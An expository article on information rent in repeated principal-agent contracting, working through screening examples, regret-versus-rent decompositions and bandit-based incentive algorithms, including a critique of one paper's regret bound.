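# Information rent in repeated contracting when principal and agent are both learning

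## Principals, agents and the rent that private information earns

Information rent is the payoff a person earns because the party who pays him does not know something about him. In the standard model, a principal ("she") offers payments and wants an agent ("he") to take particular actions. The agent chooses the action and has private preferences over his options. Examples of principals include a clinic that pays patients to keep taking a drug, a landlord who lets a field to a tenant, and a seller who must set a price without knowing the buyer's valuation.

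Many of these pairs deal with each other repeatedly. The clinic pays the patient every week, and his choices each week are further evidence of how much he dislikes the drug. The better the clinic knows this, the less it needs to pay him. The patient may realize this and adjust his choices accordingly. He may also be unsure, at least at first, how much he dislikes the drug. Contract theory explains why private information is worth money, and learning theory, the study of how to choose well from experience, explains how fast the principal can learn it.

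### Hidden preferences and hidden actions

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace the problem to the combination of conflicting aims and private information. Without private information, a contract could completely control an agent whose aims differed from the principal's, and an agent who shared her aims would have no reason to hide what he knew.

Under adverse selection, the agent knows something about himself that the principal does not, such as his costs or his tastes. Under moral hazard, the agent does something that the principal cannot observe. Laffont and Martimort concede that "hidden knowledge" would probably be a better name for adverse selection. Adam Smith described a case of moral hazard in 1776, when he reported that French landowners complained about sharecroppers using the master's cattle for carting instead of cultivation. The tenants kept all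 the money from carting but had to share the harvest.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example of how a hidden action reduces the principal's profit. The agent can make no effort at no cost, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1 or work hard at a cost of 2. The principal sees only the result, which is worth 0, 1 or 7 to her. Hard work produces the 7 five times in six and is worth 6 to her on average, while moderate effort produces the 7 half the time. If she could watch him, she would pay 2 for hard work and keep 4. Because she can't, her best contract pays 3 when the result is 7 and nothing otherwise. At any lower payment, he would prefer moderate effort. He expects to receive 2.5, which leaves him 0.5 after his costs, and she keeps 3.5. His 0.5 is also a rent, but it comes from his unobserved effort and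 a rule that payments can never be negative.

Both problems can occur at once. In *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020), the principal observes the outcome but not the agent's action or his type, meaning whatever the agent privately knows about himself. The rent discussed from here on comes mainly from hidden preferences. The principal can see what the agent does but has to work out how much he minds doing it.

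### One offer, two types

A firm wants to buy a quantity q from a supplier. The goods are worth 10q − q²/2 to the firm, so each unit is worth less than the one before. The supplier's cost per unit is either 2 or 4, with equal probability. The supplier knows his cost, but the firm knows only the probabilities. The firm makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the supplier refuses, both get nothing. The model is Laffont and Martimort's, and the numbers are illustrative.

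Suppose first that she knows his cost. She buys until the last unit is worth what it costs to make, which means 8 units from a low-cost supplier or 6 from a high-cost one. She pays 16 for the 8 units or 24 for the 6, which covers his costs and leaves him no profit. Her net gain is 32 or 18, which averages 25.

Now suppose she does not know the supplier's cost, so she offers both contracts and lets him choose. The high-cost supplier chooses the contract meant for him, because making the 8 units required by the other would cost him 32 and bring in only 16. The low-cost supplier also chooses the high-cost contract, because he can make its 6 units for 12 and collect 24, a profit of 12, while the contract designed for him yields zero profit.

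The low-cost agent's gain from imitation is the difference in unit cost times the quantity the principal asks of the high-cost type, here 2 × 6 = 12. One way to stop him is to raise his payment for 8 units by the same amount, from 16 to 28. He then earns 12 from either contract, so he is willing to take the one she designed for him. That 12 is his information rent, measured against the zero he would get by refusing to deal. Her average payoff drops to 19.

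The principal can do better by making the high-cost type's contract less attractive to the low-cost type. If she asks the high-cost type for 5 units instead of 6, the joint surplus from dealing with that type (the value of the goods minus their cost) falls by 0.5, but the rent she owes the low-cost type falls by 2. She can compare these figures directly because the two types are equally likely. Going from 5 to 4 loses another 1.5 of surplus and again saves 2 in rent. Going from 4 to 3 would lose 2.5 to save 2, so she stops at 4.

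| | Low-cost type: units, payment, profit | High-cost type: units, payment, profit | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows his cost | 8, 16, 0 | 6, 24, 0 | 25 |
| She does not, and keeps the quantities | 8, 28, 12 | 6, 24, 0 | 19 |
| She does not, and cuts the high-cost quantity | 8, 24, 8 | 4, 16, 0 | 20 |

The low-cost type still produces the efficient quantity and keeps a rent of 8, while the high-cost type produces less than the efficient quantity and earns no rent. On average, cutting the high-cost type's quantity lowers joint surplus by 1 and the agent's rent by 2, so the principal gains 1. Someone who cared equally about both players would not make this cut, because the rent is only a transfer between them.

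The size of the rent depends on the buyer's beliefs as well as the supplier's costs. If low-cost suppliers made up three quarters of the population or more, she would do best to buy nothing from the high-cost type. The low-cost type would then have nobody to imitate, and the rent would vanish. She cannot avoid the problem with a longer menu or an interview, because a menu with one contract per type, where each type is content to pick his own, can achieve whatever a more elaborate scheme can. This result is called the revelation principle.

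Okumura (2025), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, defines static screening rent as what an agent of a given type earns under the principal's best one-shot offer, given only her prior beliefs. In the example, this rent is 8 for the low-cost supplier and 0 for the other.

This assumes that the firm and the supplier contract only once. If they contract again, the supplier who chose the 8-unit contract has revealed that his costs are low. Unless the firm has committed not to use that information, it will next offer him 16 for 8 units, which leaves him no rent. A low-cost supplier who expects this can choose the 4-unit contract instead, which also earns him 8 today but hides his low costs. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect.

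### The repeated game

Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, study a repeated game in which the principal never sees the agent's rewards. The game lasts T rounds, and the agent has the same finite set of actions in each. At the start of a round, the principal offers an incentive π_a for each action a, which she pays if the agent takes that action. The agent sees the offers and picks one action. Before any payment, action a is worth s_a to the agent and θ_a to the principal on average, so their expected payoffs are s_a + π_a and θ_a − π_a. The principal then observes which action the agent took and her own reward, which varies randomly around θ_a.

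In the worked example, a medical provider pays a patient to take statins. The patient chooses among four levels of adherence, and the provider reviews his adherence weekly for 2,100 weeks, roughly from age 40 to 80. She can count his pills but cannot observe how much the side effects bother him.

In the supplier example, the principal knew the two possible costs and their odds, but here she starts out knowing only a range in which the mean rewards must lie. She has to learn her own θ_a as well as the agent's s_a. The agent can always ignore the incentives and take his favourite action, which gives him the no-incentive payoff M, the largest of the s_a. M is therefore a natural baseline for his rent, in place of the zero that the supplier got by refusing.

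What can she infer from his choices? Take a patient who values irregular use of the drug at 5 and regular use at 2. Offered 4 for regular use, he accepts, since 2 + 4 beats 5. Offered 2, he declines. From these two answers the principal learns that the gap between the two options is at least 2 and at most 4, and with more offers she can close in on the true figure, 3. In general, if he picks action i when he could have had a, then

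s_i + π_i ≥ s_a + π_a, or equivalently s_i − s_a ≥ π_a − π_i.

Each of the agent's choices gives the principal inequalities of this kind, which contain only differences between his rewards. A second patient who valued the two options at 105 and 102 would respond to every offer in the same way, because adding a constant k to every s_a raises every total by k and doesn't change which action is best. Dogan and colleagues therefore set the reward of the first action to zero and measure the others relative to it.

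This loss matters little for setting incentives. To move the patient to regular use, she has to make up the gap of 3, and she can learn that gap from his choices, but only if he chooses honestly. A patient who behaves as though the gap were 6 produces the same record as one whose gap really is 6, and if regular use is worth enough to her, she will end up paying him about 6. An agent's extra rent is what he gains by acting on feigned preferences instead of his true ones.

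### What the players know and how far ahead they look

A myopic agent takes the best action for the current round and ignores its effect on later offers. The patient above was myopic when he accepted 4. A forward-looking agent accepts a loss now to get better offers later. He might turn down the 4, giving up 1 this week, so that the provider concludes she must pay more. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, model such an agent with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one round away counts γ times as much as a reward today, a reward two rounds away counts γ² times as much, and so on. An agent with γ near 0 is therefore close to myopic.

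An agent can sometimes mislead a trusting principal at little cost. Suppose a seller knows that a buyer's valuation v lies between 0 and 1 and searches for it by halving the range, starting with a price of ½. A buyer with v close to 1 who refuses that first price will never see a price above ½ again. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) likewise points out that a single lie can push the seller's prices below v/2.

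An informed agent knows his own mean rewards, but a learning agent must estimate them by trying actions. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, give the example of a company that pools the storage in its customers' batteries and sells it to an electricity utility. The company cannot know what a given contract will earn, because that depends on the weather, demand and market prices. It chooses according to its current estimates but occasionally tries other options to learn more. The inequalities above may therefore not hold, because a learning agent who picks i over a may be wrong about which is better for him. The principal has to allow for his mistakes as well as her own.

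Both players may then face a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option chosen. Trying a doubtful option means giving up a round with the one that looks best so far. The principal also cannot take the actions herself, so to learn what an action is worth to her, she must pay the agent enough to take it.

Her regret is her cumulative shortfall against a principal who knows all the mean rewards from the start. If it grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and about 100 after 10,000, so her average loss per round drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and keeps falling. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, her average loss does not shrink. Agents can use learning rules too, including no-regret algorithms, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action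 in hindsight. "Regret" in that term refers to the agent's regret, not the principal's.

Commitment is the principal's ability to bind herself to future offers whatever she learns. One-shot models assume it, since a court enforces the contract. Repeated-game models differ in what she announces and when. The seller in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* announces her entire pricing algorithm before the first round, so the buyer can work out how each refusal will affect later prices. A principal without commitment chooses each offer afresh, so the agent has to guess how she will use what she has learned.

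### Who gains?

In a round, the two players can together earn at most the total surplus W, the largest value of s_a + θ_a. A principal who knew everything could pay the agent just enough to take the action that produces W, leaving him with his no-incentive payoff M and keeping the rest. She does not know everything, but she can learn the agent's preferences from his choices. The literature gives five answers to who gains from this learning and by how much, and they conflict partly because they rest on different assumptions about the agent.

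- The principal can learn his preferences at little cost, because her regret against an informed agent who acts on his true rewards grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, as Dogan and colleagues prove.
- A patient agent keeps a rent in every round, because he can go on acting on feigned preferences, and in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) the seller can drive her average regret to zero only if the buyer discounts the future heavily enough.
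- An agent's ignorance limits his rent, because someone who does not know the principal's rewards, or even his own, cannot work out which pretence would pay best.
- Learning creates a rent of its own, because whatever the agent discovers while trying actions is a new piece of private information, and the principal has to pay for that too.
- A learning agent loses his rent, because a principal who knows his learning rule can exploit it, and in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) a seller takes almost the whole value of the trade from a buyer who nearly always picks whatever has paid best so far.

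## How the agent's gain is measured

An information rent is measured as the agent's payoff minus some other payoff, and researchers differ on which payoff to subtract. Suppose a seller deals with the same buyer every day. She believes that his valuation v is 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability, and in fact it is 3. Over the whole relationship he buys every day at an average price of 1.5, so he earns an average of 1.5 a day. There are four possible answers to how much of this he owes to her ignorance, depending on which payoff is subtracted.

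| Baseline | Its value for this buyer | His payoff minus the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No-incentive payoff, M | 0 | 1.5 |
| Payoff from truthful play | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Static screening rent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full surplus | 3 | −1.5 |

The buyer can always decline to buy and earn 0, so M is 0. A seller who knew the buyer's valuation would charge him 3, which would also leave him with 0. The 1.5 he earns above M therefore comes entirely from his private information.

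The payoff from truthful play is what the buyer would have earned by buying whenever the price was below 3. The table assumes that the seller would then have raised her price towards 3 within a few days, leaving him an average of 0.2. The remaining 1.3 is his extra rent, which he gained by acting as if his valuation were lower. This baseline also depends on how the seller sets prices. If she had learned more slowly, truthful play would have earned him more, and his extra rent would be smaller.

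A buyer's static screening rent is his valuation minus the seller's best price if she could make only one offer, or zero if that is negative, as Okumura shows. A price of 1 always sells and brings in 1. A price of 2 sells two times in three and brings in 4/3 on average, while a price of 3 sells one time in three and brings in 1. She would therefore charge 2, and a buyer with v = 3 would earn 1. As in the supplier example, the rent depends on her beliefs. If half of all buyers had a valuation of 3 and a quarter each had 1 and 2, prices of 2 and 3 would both bring in 1.5 on average. Okumura breaks such ties in favour of the higher price, so the same buyer's rent would drop from 1 to 0. Okumura treats the static screening rent as the least that a well-designed learning algorithm should secure for its owner.

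The agent can get at most the full surplus. The trade is worth 3, and this buyer gets half of it. "Full surplus extraction" means that the seller pushes the buyer's share to zero. In the model with several actions, the agent can get at most W, but he can secure M without the principal's help, so the two players divide only W − M.

### Regret as lost surplus plus rent

Dogan and colleagues give an example with three actions, worth s = (0, 4, 3) to the agent and θ = (1, 8, 2) to the principal. The joint rewards are 1, 12 and 5, so W = 12, and the agent's favourite action gives him M = 4. Both players like action 2 best, so a principal who knows these values offers nothing. The agent takes action 2 and earns 4, she earns 8, and his rent over M is zero.

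More generally, a fully informed principal who wants action j must pay the agent M − s_j, the difference between his reward from his favourite action and his reward from j. This leaves her with θ_j + s_j − M. Since M is the same for every action, she does best by choosing the action with the largest joint reward, W, and earns W − M. Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) measure the principal's regret against this benchmark in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*.

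Now take a round in which the agent chooses action A and she pays him π_A. She earns θ_A − π_A. Her regret for the round is the difference, and adding and subtracting s_A splits it in two:

(W − M) − (θ_A − π_A) = (W − s_A − θ_A) + (s_A + π_A − M).

The first bracket on the right is the surplus lost because A was not the best action for the principal and agent together. The second is the agent's rent over M. Here are five rounds that could occur in the three-action example, assuming the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor.

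| What happens | Agent earns | Principal earns | Her regret | Surplus lost | Rent over M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She offers nothing, he takes action 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She pays 2 for action 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| She pays 4 for action 1 | 4 | −3 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| She pays 10 for action 1 | 10 | −9 | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| She offers nothing, he takes action 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The principal may pay for action 1, even though it looks like a poor choice, because she does not yet know what it is worth to her. The algorithm in Dogan and colleagues' paper starts by offering the largest allowed incentive for each action in turn.

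The lost surplus can't be negative, because W is the most that the pair can earn. If the agent never does worse than M, his rent can't be negative either, and his cumulative rent can't exceed her cumulative regret. A proof that her regret is small therefore also shows that his rent is small. If she loses at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, he gains at most 0.01 a round over M on average.

The converse does not hold, because the principal's regret can be high even when the agent gains nothing. When she pays 4 for action 1, for example, she loses 11 and he gains nothing. Her regret may be high only because she spent a long time trying bad actions or offered too little for a good one.

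In the model of Scheid and colleagues, the agent never falls below M, because incentives are never negative and he always takes the best offer of the round. But he falls below it in the last row of the table, where he takes action 3 without being paid. He might do this by mistake, or to persuade her that he prefers action 3. His total rent still cannot exceed her total regret, but early losses like this offset some of what he collects later, so his cumulative rent can look modest even though he is paid well by the end.

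How closely regret follows rent also depends on the principal's preferences. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (Guo and Shmaya, 2025) studies a regulator who does not know a monopolist's costs or the demand for its product. The regulator values consumers' surplus plus a fraction α of the firm's profit, and regret is again the payoff under complete information minus the payoff achieved. Guo and Shmaya prove that this regret is a weighted sum of distortion, meaning lost surplus, and the firm's profit, with a weight of 1 − α on profit. At α = 0, each unit of profit adds a unit of regret, as it does for the principal here. At α = 1, the regulator is indifferent to how surplus is divided, so regret measures only distortion.

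### When low regret does not limit the rent

The identity compares the principal with someone who knows the agent's preferences. Wu and colleagues use a weaker benchmark, the best a principal could do in a single round with a myopic agent, although the agent in their model is forward-looking. Their benchmark principal still relies on the agent to report his type, so she already gives up the rent needed to get honest reports. Regret against her can therefore be close to zero while the agent's rent over M remains large.

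Papers also differ in what they charge to the principal. In their paper on learning agents, Dogan and colleagues subtract the incentives on all the actions from her reward, although the agent collects only the one attached to his choice. This adds a third term to the identity:

regret = (W − s_A − θ_A) + (s_A + π_A − M) + the sum of π_a over every action a other than A.

Nobody receives the money in the third term. The term is zero when the principal puts an incentive on only one action and the agent takes it. While she is exploring, however, she draws a random incentive for every action. In the simulated battery-storage contracts, these incentives range from −20 to 60. With ten actions, they add up to 200 on average, of which the agent can collect at most 60. The principal explores in nearly all of the first 214 rounds, so much of her measured regret in that period is neither lost surplus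 nor rent. If the incentives in a round are all negative, the agent can also end the round below M without having made a mistake.

### Whether a positive rent is unavoidable

In their first paper, Dogan and colleagues write that the agent has an "inherent, strictly positive information rent", as in all models of adverse selection. Yet in their three-action example, a truthful agent facing a fully informed principal earns 4, which equals M. Both statements can be true if they refer to different situations or baselines.

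The most useful reading is that the positive rent arises while the principal is still learning. She does not know how large an incentive the agent needs, so their algorithm pays her best estimate plus a safety margin of 2β_t, where

β_t = √( log N / (αN) ).

N is one less than the number of exploratory rounds so far, and α is a positive constant (unrelated to the regulator's α above). If α is 1, for example, the margin is 0.43 when N is 100 and 0.06 when N is 10,000. In the three-action example, the principal pays at least this margin for action 2, which the agent would have taken without payment. He therefore earns a strictly positive rent over M in each of these rounds, but this rent shrinks as she learns.

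A second source of positive rent is the payment needed to break ties. If the principal pays exactly M − s_j, the agent is indifferent between action j and his favourite, so even the fully informed principal in their model adds a small amount to make him choose j. In another of their examples, an incentive of 2 would make him indifferent, so she pays 2.1. His rent over M is 0.1, and she could make it as small as she liked.

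In the three-action example, the agent earns 4 and his rent over M is zero. A principal who knew everything would leave him the same 4, so it is not a reward for private information, though it would count as a rent if his payoff were measured from zero. That zero is also only a convention. Adding 100 to all three of his rewards would raise his payoff and M equally, so his rent over M would still be zero.

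Other models of adverse selection do not support the general claim. In the supplier example, the high-cost type earned no rent, and even the low-cost type earned none once low-cost suppliers were common enough. Screening theory predicts a positive rent for some types under some beliefs. When Dogan and colleagues calculate what the agent could gain by feigning other preferences, they subtract the 4 that he earns by playing truthfully. Their figure is therefore an extra rent and does not depend on any claim about an unavoidable minimum.

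### What an outside observer can infer

Suppose that a researcher obtains a clinic's payment records and finds a patient who receives 6 a week for taking his statins regularly. His rent over M is

s_A + π_A − M = π_A − (M − s_A),

the payment minus what he gives up by not taking his favourite action. The records contain the payment but not the sacrifice. If he values irregular use at 6 more than regular use, his rent is zero. If he values it at only 3 more, his rent is 3 a week. Without further assumptions, the researcher can say only that the rent is no more than the 6 he was paid.

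Records of every offer, accepted or rejected, would narrow the range of possible gains, but only if the agent chose honestly, because a feigned gap leaves the same records as a real one. If the agent is learning, the researcher also has to assume something about how often he chooses wrongly. Dogan and colleagues assume that, after an initial period, the probability of a wrong choice in round t is at most a constant times √(log 2t)/√t.

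The other baselines require even more information. To calculate the extra rent, the researcher must know what the clinic would have offered a patient who behaved differently. The clinic never made those offers, so the researcher would have to reconstruct them from the clinic's rule for setting payments. The static screening rent depends on what the clinic believed before the first payment, and the full surplus depends on what each level of adherence is worth to the clinic.

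Work on online advertising shows how researchers can fill such a gap with an assumption about behaviour. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* cites a study of advertisers bidding on Bing, in which Nekipelov and colleagues found, for most bidders, a value per click at which the bidder's regret was low. If that is the bidder's true value, a researcher can calculate his surplus by subtracting what he paid from the value of his clicks. But a bidder who consistently acted as if a click were worth less to him than it was could also have low regret at the lower value, and the researcher would then underestimate his surplus.

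## The view that the principal can learn preferences at little cost

The case for this view is strongest when the agent knows his own rewards and is myopic. In an example from Dogan and colleagues, a forest owner knows what he could earn by clearing his land, but the government that pays him to keep the trees does not. If he takes the better deal each year, his choices are reliable evidence of that amount. The government can find it by varying its offers, and the only question is how much the search costs.

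Scheid and colleagues point out that in many applications the principal meets a different agent each round, and each deals with her only once, so it is reasonable to model agents as myopic. Such an agent gains nothing by seeming hard to please, because any better offer would go to somebody else. However, their model requires all these agents to have the same rewards. If the agents differ, the principal learns how preferences vary across the population but not what the next agent wants. She is then like the firm with low-cost and high-cost suppliers, where some types can keep a rent however long she studies them.

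### Narrowing down the agent's rewards

Dogan and colleagues estimate the agent's rewards with any set of rewards that satisfies all the inequalities implied by the agent's choices so far. Suppose the agent's true rewards are s = (0, 4, 3), as in the earlier three-action example, and the principal makes three offers. She again fixes the reward of action 1 at zero.

| Offers for actions 1, 2 and 3 | His totals | He takes | What she learns |
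|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 4 | Action 2 | s_2 is at least 3 |
| 4.5, 0, 2 | 4.5, 4, 5 | Action 3 | s_3 is at least 2.5 |
| 5, 0.5, 1.5 | 5, 4.5, 4.5 | Action 1 | s_2 is at most 4.5 and s_3 at most 3.5 |

She now knows that s_2 lies between 3 and 4.5 and that s_3 lies between 2.5 and 3.5. The first two choices also compare actions 2 and 3 directly, but those comparisons don't narrow the ranges further. Any pair of values in these ranges is a valid estimate, including s_2 = 3 and s_3 = 3.5, which gets the agent's favourite action wrong. The method makes no assumption about how his rewards are distributed, and linear programming can find a valid estimate.

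To shrink the ranges, the principal sometimes draws all her offers at random. Take a wrong set of rewards, in which at least one entry is off by more than β. Dogan and colleagues prove that a random offer rules it out with probability at least αβ², where α is a positive constant. The chance that it survives N such offers is therefore at most

(1 − αβ²)^N ≤ exp(−αNβ²).

The probability of a mistake is tiny once β is well above 1/√(αN). The paper's safety margin is 2β_t, where β_t is this threshold multiplied by √(log N), which makes a mistake sufficiently unlikely.

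The constant α can be very small. Its guaranteed value in the proof includes a factor of less than one half for each action beyond the second, so with ten actions that value is below 1/256. The margin is then more than 16 times as large as at α = 1, so after 100 exploratory rounds it would be about 7 instead of 0.43. Scheid and colleagues criticise the resulting guarantee because it worsens exponentially with the number of actions.

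### What the safety margin costs

After trying each action once, the principal explores in round t with probability m/t, where m is a constant that she chooses. She always explores in the first m rounds. In the other rounds, she picks the action that looks most profitable and offers the estimated gap between it and the agent's favourite, plus 2β_t. If each of the two estimates behind the gap can be off by β_t, the gap can be off by 2β_t, so this margin is just enough to ensure he accepts.

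The agent collects the margin. His rent over M is 2β_t if the estimated gap is exactly right, less if the estimate is too low, and up to 4β_t if it is too high.

Dogan and colleagues state that the principal's regret over T rounds is of order √(T log T), but the proof in their appendix does not establish this. The number of exploratory rounds rises only when the principal explores, yet their bound on the total cost of the margins treats it as rising by one in every round in which she does not. When she explores in round t with probability m/t, only about m(1 + log(T/m)) of the first T rounds are exploratory, and an earlier step of the same proof uses a similar logarithmic count. The margin therefore shrinks far more slowly than the bound requires. The table below takes α = 1 and m = 100.

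| Rounds played | Expected exploratory rounds | Margin she still pays | Regret per round under the leading term of the stated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 560 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,020 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 2,400 | 0.11 | 0.00004 |

A better proof would not establish the bound for this algorithm. In the three-action example, once the principal knows that both players like action 2 best, her regret in each non-exploratory round is exactly the margin. Over a million rounds, the margins total more than 160,000, and their sum grows almost in proportion to T. The agent's choices in non-exploratory rounds may improve her estimate, but they do not reduce what she pays, because only exploratory rounds count in the formula for the margin.

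More exploration would largely solve the problem. If the principal explored in about t^(2/3) of the first t rounds, the regret from exploring and from the margins would each grow like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Her average regret would then fall to zero reasonably fast, though still more slowly than the stated bound implies.

### Forty years of statin payments

Dogan and colleagues tested their algorithm by simulating the statin payments described earlier. At the four levels of adherence, a patient takes the drug on roughly 5, 25, 60 or 90 per cent of days. If δ is that fraction, his weekly reward in dollars is

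bδ − 4.07δ²,

where b is the benefit he perceives and the second term covers cost, effort and side effects. The value of b varies widely between patients. Dogan and colleagues draw it from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.08 and a standard deviation of 12.98, which they chose to match the poor long-term adherence found in earlier research.

A patient with the average b prefers 25 per cent adherence, and the provider would have to pay him about $1.69 a week to reach 90 per cent. She would have to pay about $12.55 a week to a patient one standard deviation below the average, who thinks the drug does him harm. The provider wants to minimise total healthcare costs and payments, so for some patients full adherence isn't worth the payment. She does not know b and has to learn it separately for each patient.

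Dogan and colleagues compared initial exploration periods of 13, 19 and 26 weeks out of 2,100, using ten patients and ten repetitions. Going from 13 to 19 weeks cut the provider's regret by about 71 per cent, but going to 26 made her results slightly worse. In most weeks, the patient chose the level the provider was aiming for, and over time that level increasingly matched the one that was best for her.

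These results show that the estimator works on a realistic problem, but they are weak evidence for the regret bound. Dogan and colleagues plot the logarithm of cumulative regret and find its growth consistent with their theory, but the logarithm would also flatten over time if regret grew in proportion to the number of weeks. They also rescale the theoretical margin to fit the observed errors, so comparing the two tests only how quickly the errors shrink.

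The simulated patient is also programmed to choose truthfully. Each week, he picks the level with the highest sum of true reward and payment. He never makes a mistake, his perceived benefit stays the same for 40 years, and he never turns down money in the hope of a better offer. The simulation therefore measures how fast a provider can learn from honest choices, but it cannot show whether patients would choose honestly.

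### Searching for the smallest sufficient payment

Scheid and colleagues reach nearly the square-root rate with a simpler method. The principal has to learn how much she must pay for each action and how much each action is worth to her. Their algorithm, IPA, handles these two tasks one after the other.

The model assumes that all the agent's rewards are between 0 and 1, so the smallest sufficient payment for each action, M − s_a, is also between 0 and 1. Here are the five actions that Scheid and colleagues used in their experiment.

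| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the agent, s_a | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Worth to the principal, θ_a | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Least sufficient payment | 0.35 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| What she would keep | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.31 | 0.25 |

The principal finds each payment by binary search, halving the remaining range with each offer. For action 3, she first offers 0.5. The agent accepts, since 0.73 + 0.5 is more than the 0.99 he gets from action 2. She then offers 0.25, which he refuses because 0.73 + 0.25 is less than 0.99. The smallest payment he will accept is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5, so she tries 0.375 next.

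The principal makes log₂ T offers per action, rounded up. With T = 1,000,000, that is 20 offers per action, or 100 search rounds for all five actions, after which she knows each payment to within a millionth. She then offers the upper end of the range plus another millionth, so that the agent is never indifferent. She therefore overpays by at most 2/T, or two millionths, in each of the remaining 999,900 rounds, and by less than 2 in total over those rounds.

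The agent also earns rent during the search. When he accepts an offer, the offer exceeds the least sufficient payment by at most half the current range. When he refuses, he takes his favourite action and earns M. His rent from the search is therefore less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 per action. For action 3, it is about 0.44. With five actions, his total rent over M is less than 5 + 2 = 7 in a million rounds, and more rounds would not raise that limit.

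### The cost of learning her own rewards

Once she knows what to pay, the principal faces an ordinary bandit problem, in which choosing action a earns her θ_a minus a known payment. She can use any standard bandit algorithm. Scheid and colleagues use one called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far, with a larger bonus for actions it has tried less often, and picks the action with the highest total. They prove that the principal's regret is at most

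2 + (1 + D)(1 + K log₂ T) + the regret of the bandit algorithm,

where K is the number of actions and D is the difference between her largest and smallest θ_a. The 2 pays for the margins, and the next term covers the search.

With UCB, the total is at most of order √(KT log T), whatever the rewards are. If some actions are clearly worse than the best one, a second bound applies that grows only like log T. For the five actions above and a million rounds, the second bound is about 5,100, or 0.005 a round. The agent's rent is below 7, so almost all of this bound allows for surplus lost in rounds when the principal bought the wrong action because she did not yet know its value to her.

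Even a principal who knew all the agent's preferences could not avoid that loss. Scheid and colleagues show this with a classical result about bandits. For any algorithm that performs reasonably well on every problem, regret must eventually grow at least in proportion to log T, at a rate that depends on how hard the actions are to tell apart. In the example, the rate is about 16 log T, or roughly 220 after a million rounds. The principal can lose hundreds or thousands because she doesn't know her own rewards, while the agent gains less than 7 because she doesn't know his preferences. This comparison is the best evidence for the view that she can learn preferences at little cost.

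The experiment agrees with the theory. Over 10,000 rounds, averaged across 100 runs, IPA had almost the same regret as UCB run by a principal who already knew the agent's rewards. The algorithm of Dogan and colleagues did worse, and its performance depended heavily on m. When m was below 500, it explored too little, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds on some runs. Above 500, it explored more than it needed to. Even at m = 500, the principal explores in about 2,000 of the 10,000 rounds and still pays a margin of about 0.12 at the end. With IPA, the principal searches for 70 rounds and then pays a margin of at most 0.0002.

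IPA costs the principal so little because it treats every answer as correct. Like the seller who halves her price range, the principal never revisits an answer. If the agent refused the first offer for action 3, by mistake or on purpose, the principal would keep paying about 0.5 for an action she could have had for 0.26.

### When the options change from round to round

In many applications, the available actions change each time. For example, a shipper who pays a haulier to take particular routes has new routes to fill every week. Scheid and colleagues extend their method to this case by describing each action with d numerical features. The principal's and the agent's rewards are both weighted sums of these features, with different weights, and the principal knows neither set of weights.

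The principal can no longer complete the search first, because the actions she needs to ask about may not be available yet. She searches whenever the current options include two whose difference in value to the agent she does not yet know to within 1/T. She offers 3 for one of them, 3 + x for the other and nothing for the rest. In this model, the values of any two actions to the agent differ by at most 2, so he will choose one of the pair. If he takes the action with the smaller payment, she learns that he prefers it by at least x. His choice rules out some of the weights she still considers possible.

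Scheid and colleagues prove that the principal needs at most 192 d log(dT) such rounds. With five features and a million rounds, that is about 14,800, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Her regret is of order d√T log T. No algorithm can do better than order d√T even when the agent's preferences are known, so here too the search adds little regret. Scheid and colleagues did not simulate this version. It requires the centre of mass of a many-sided region, which is very hard to compute exactly. They describe the implementation as significant work, although fast approximations exist.

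### When the principal can offer only a share

*Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who can offer only a linear contract, which pays the agent a single percentage of whatever his action brings in. In the settings discussed so far, she could attach any sum to any action. A new agent arrives each round and takes the action that is best for himself, so no agent has a reason to mislead her. She knows what each action brings in but not what it costs him. The costs are again weighted sums of d features, whose weights she has to learn.

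One of their examples has three actions, besides doing nothing.

| | Brings in | Costs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

If the principal offers 24 per cent, the agent's share doesn't cover the cost of any action, so he does nothing and she earns nothing. At 25 per cent, he breaks even on action 1, and she keeps 3 if he breaks ties in her favour. Offering one percentage point too little therefore loses her everything she could have earned that round.

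A seller faces the same kind of sudden drop in payoff, because a price slightly above the buyer's valuation loses the sale. Yet she can learn what to charge while losing very little revenue. Earlier work reviewed by Feng and colleagues shows that a seller's regret against myopic buyers can grow as slowly as d log log T, and log log T is only 2.6 after a million rounds. She achieves this by raising her price cautiously, since a lost sale costs her much more than a sale at slightly too low a price. She also knows in advance what a sale is worth to her, unlike the principal in Scheid and colleagues' model.

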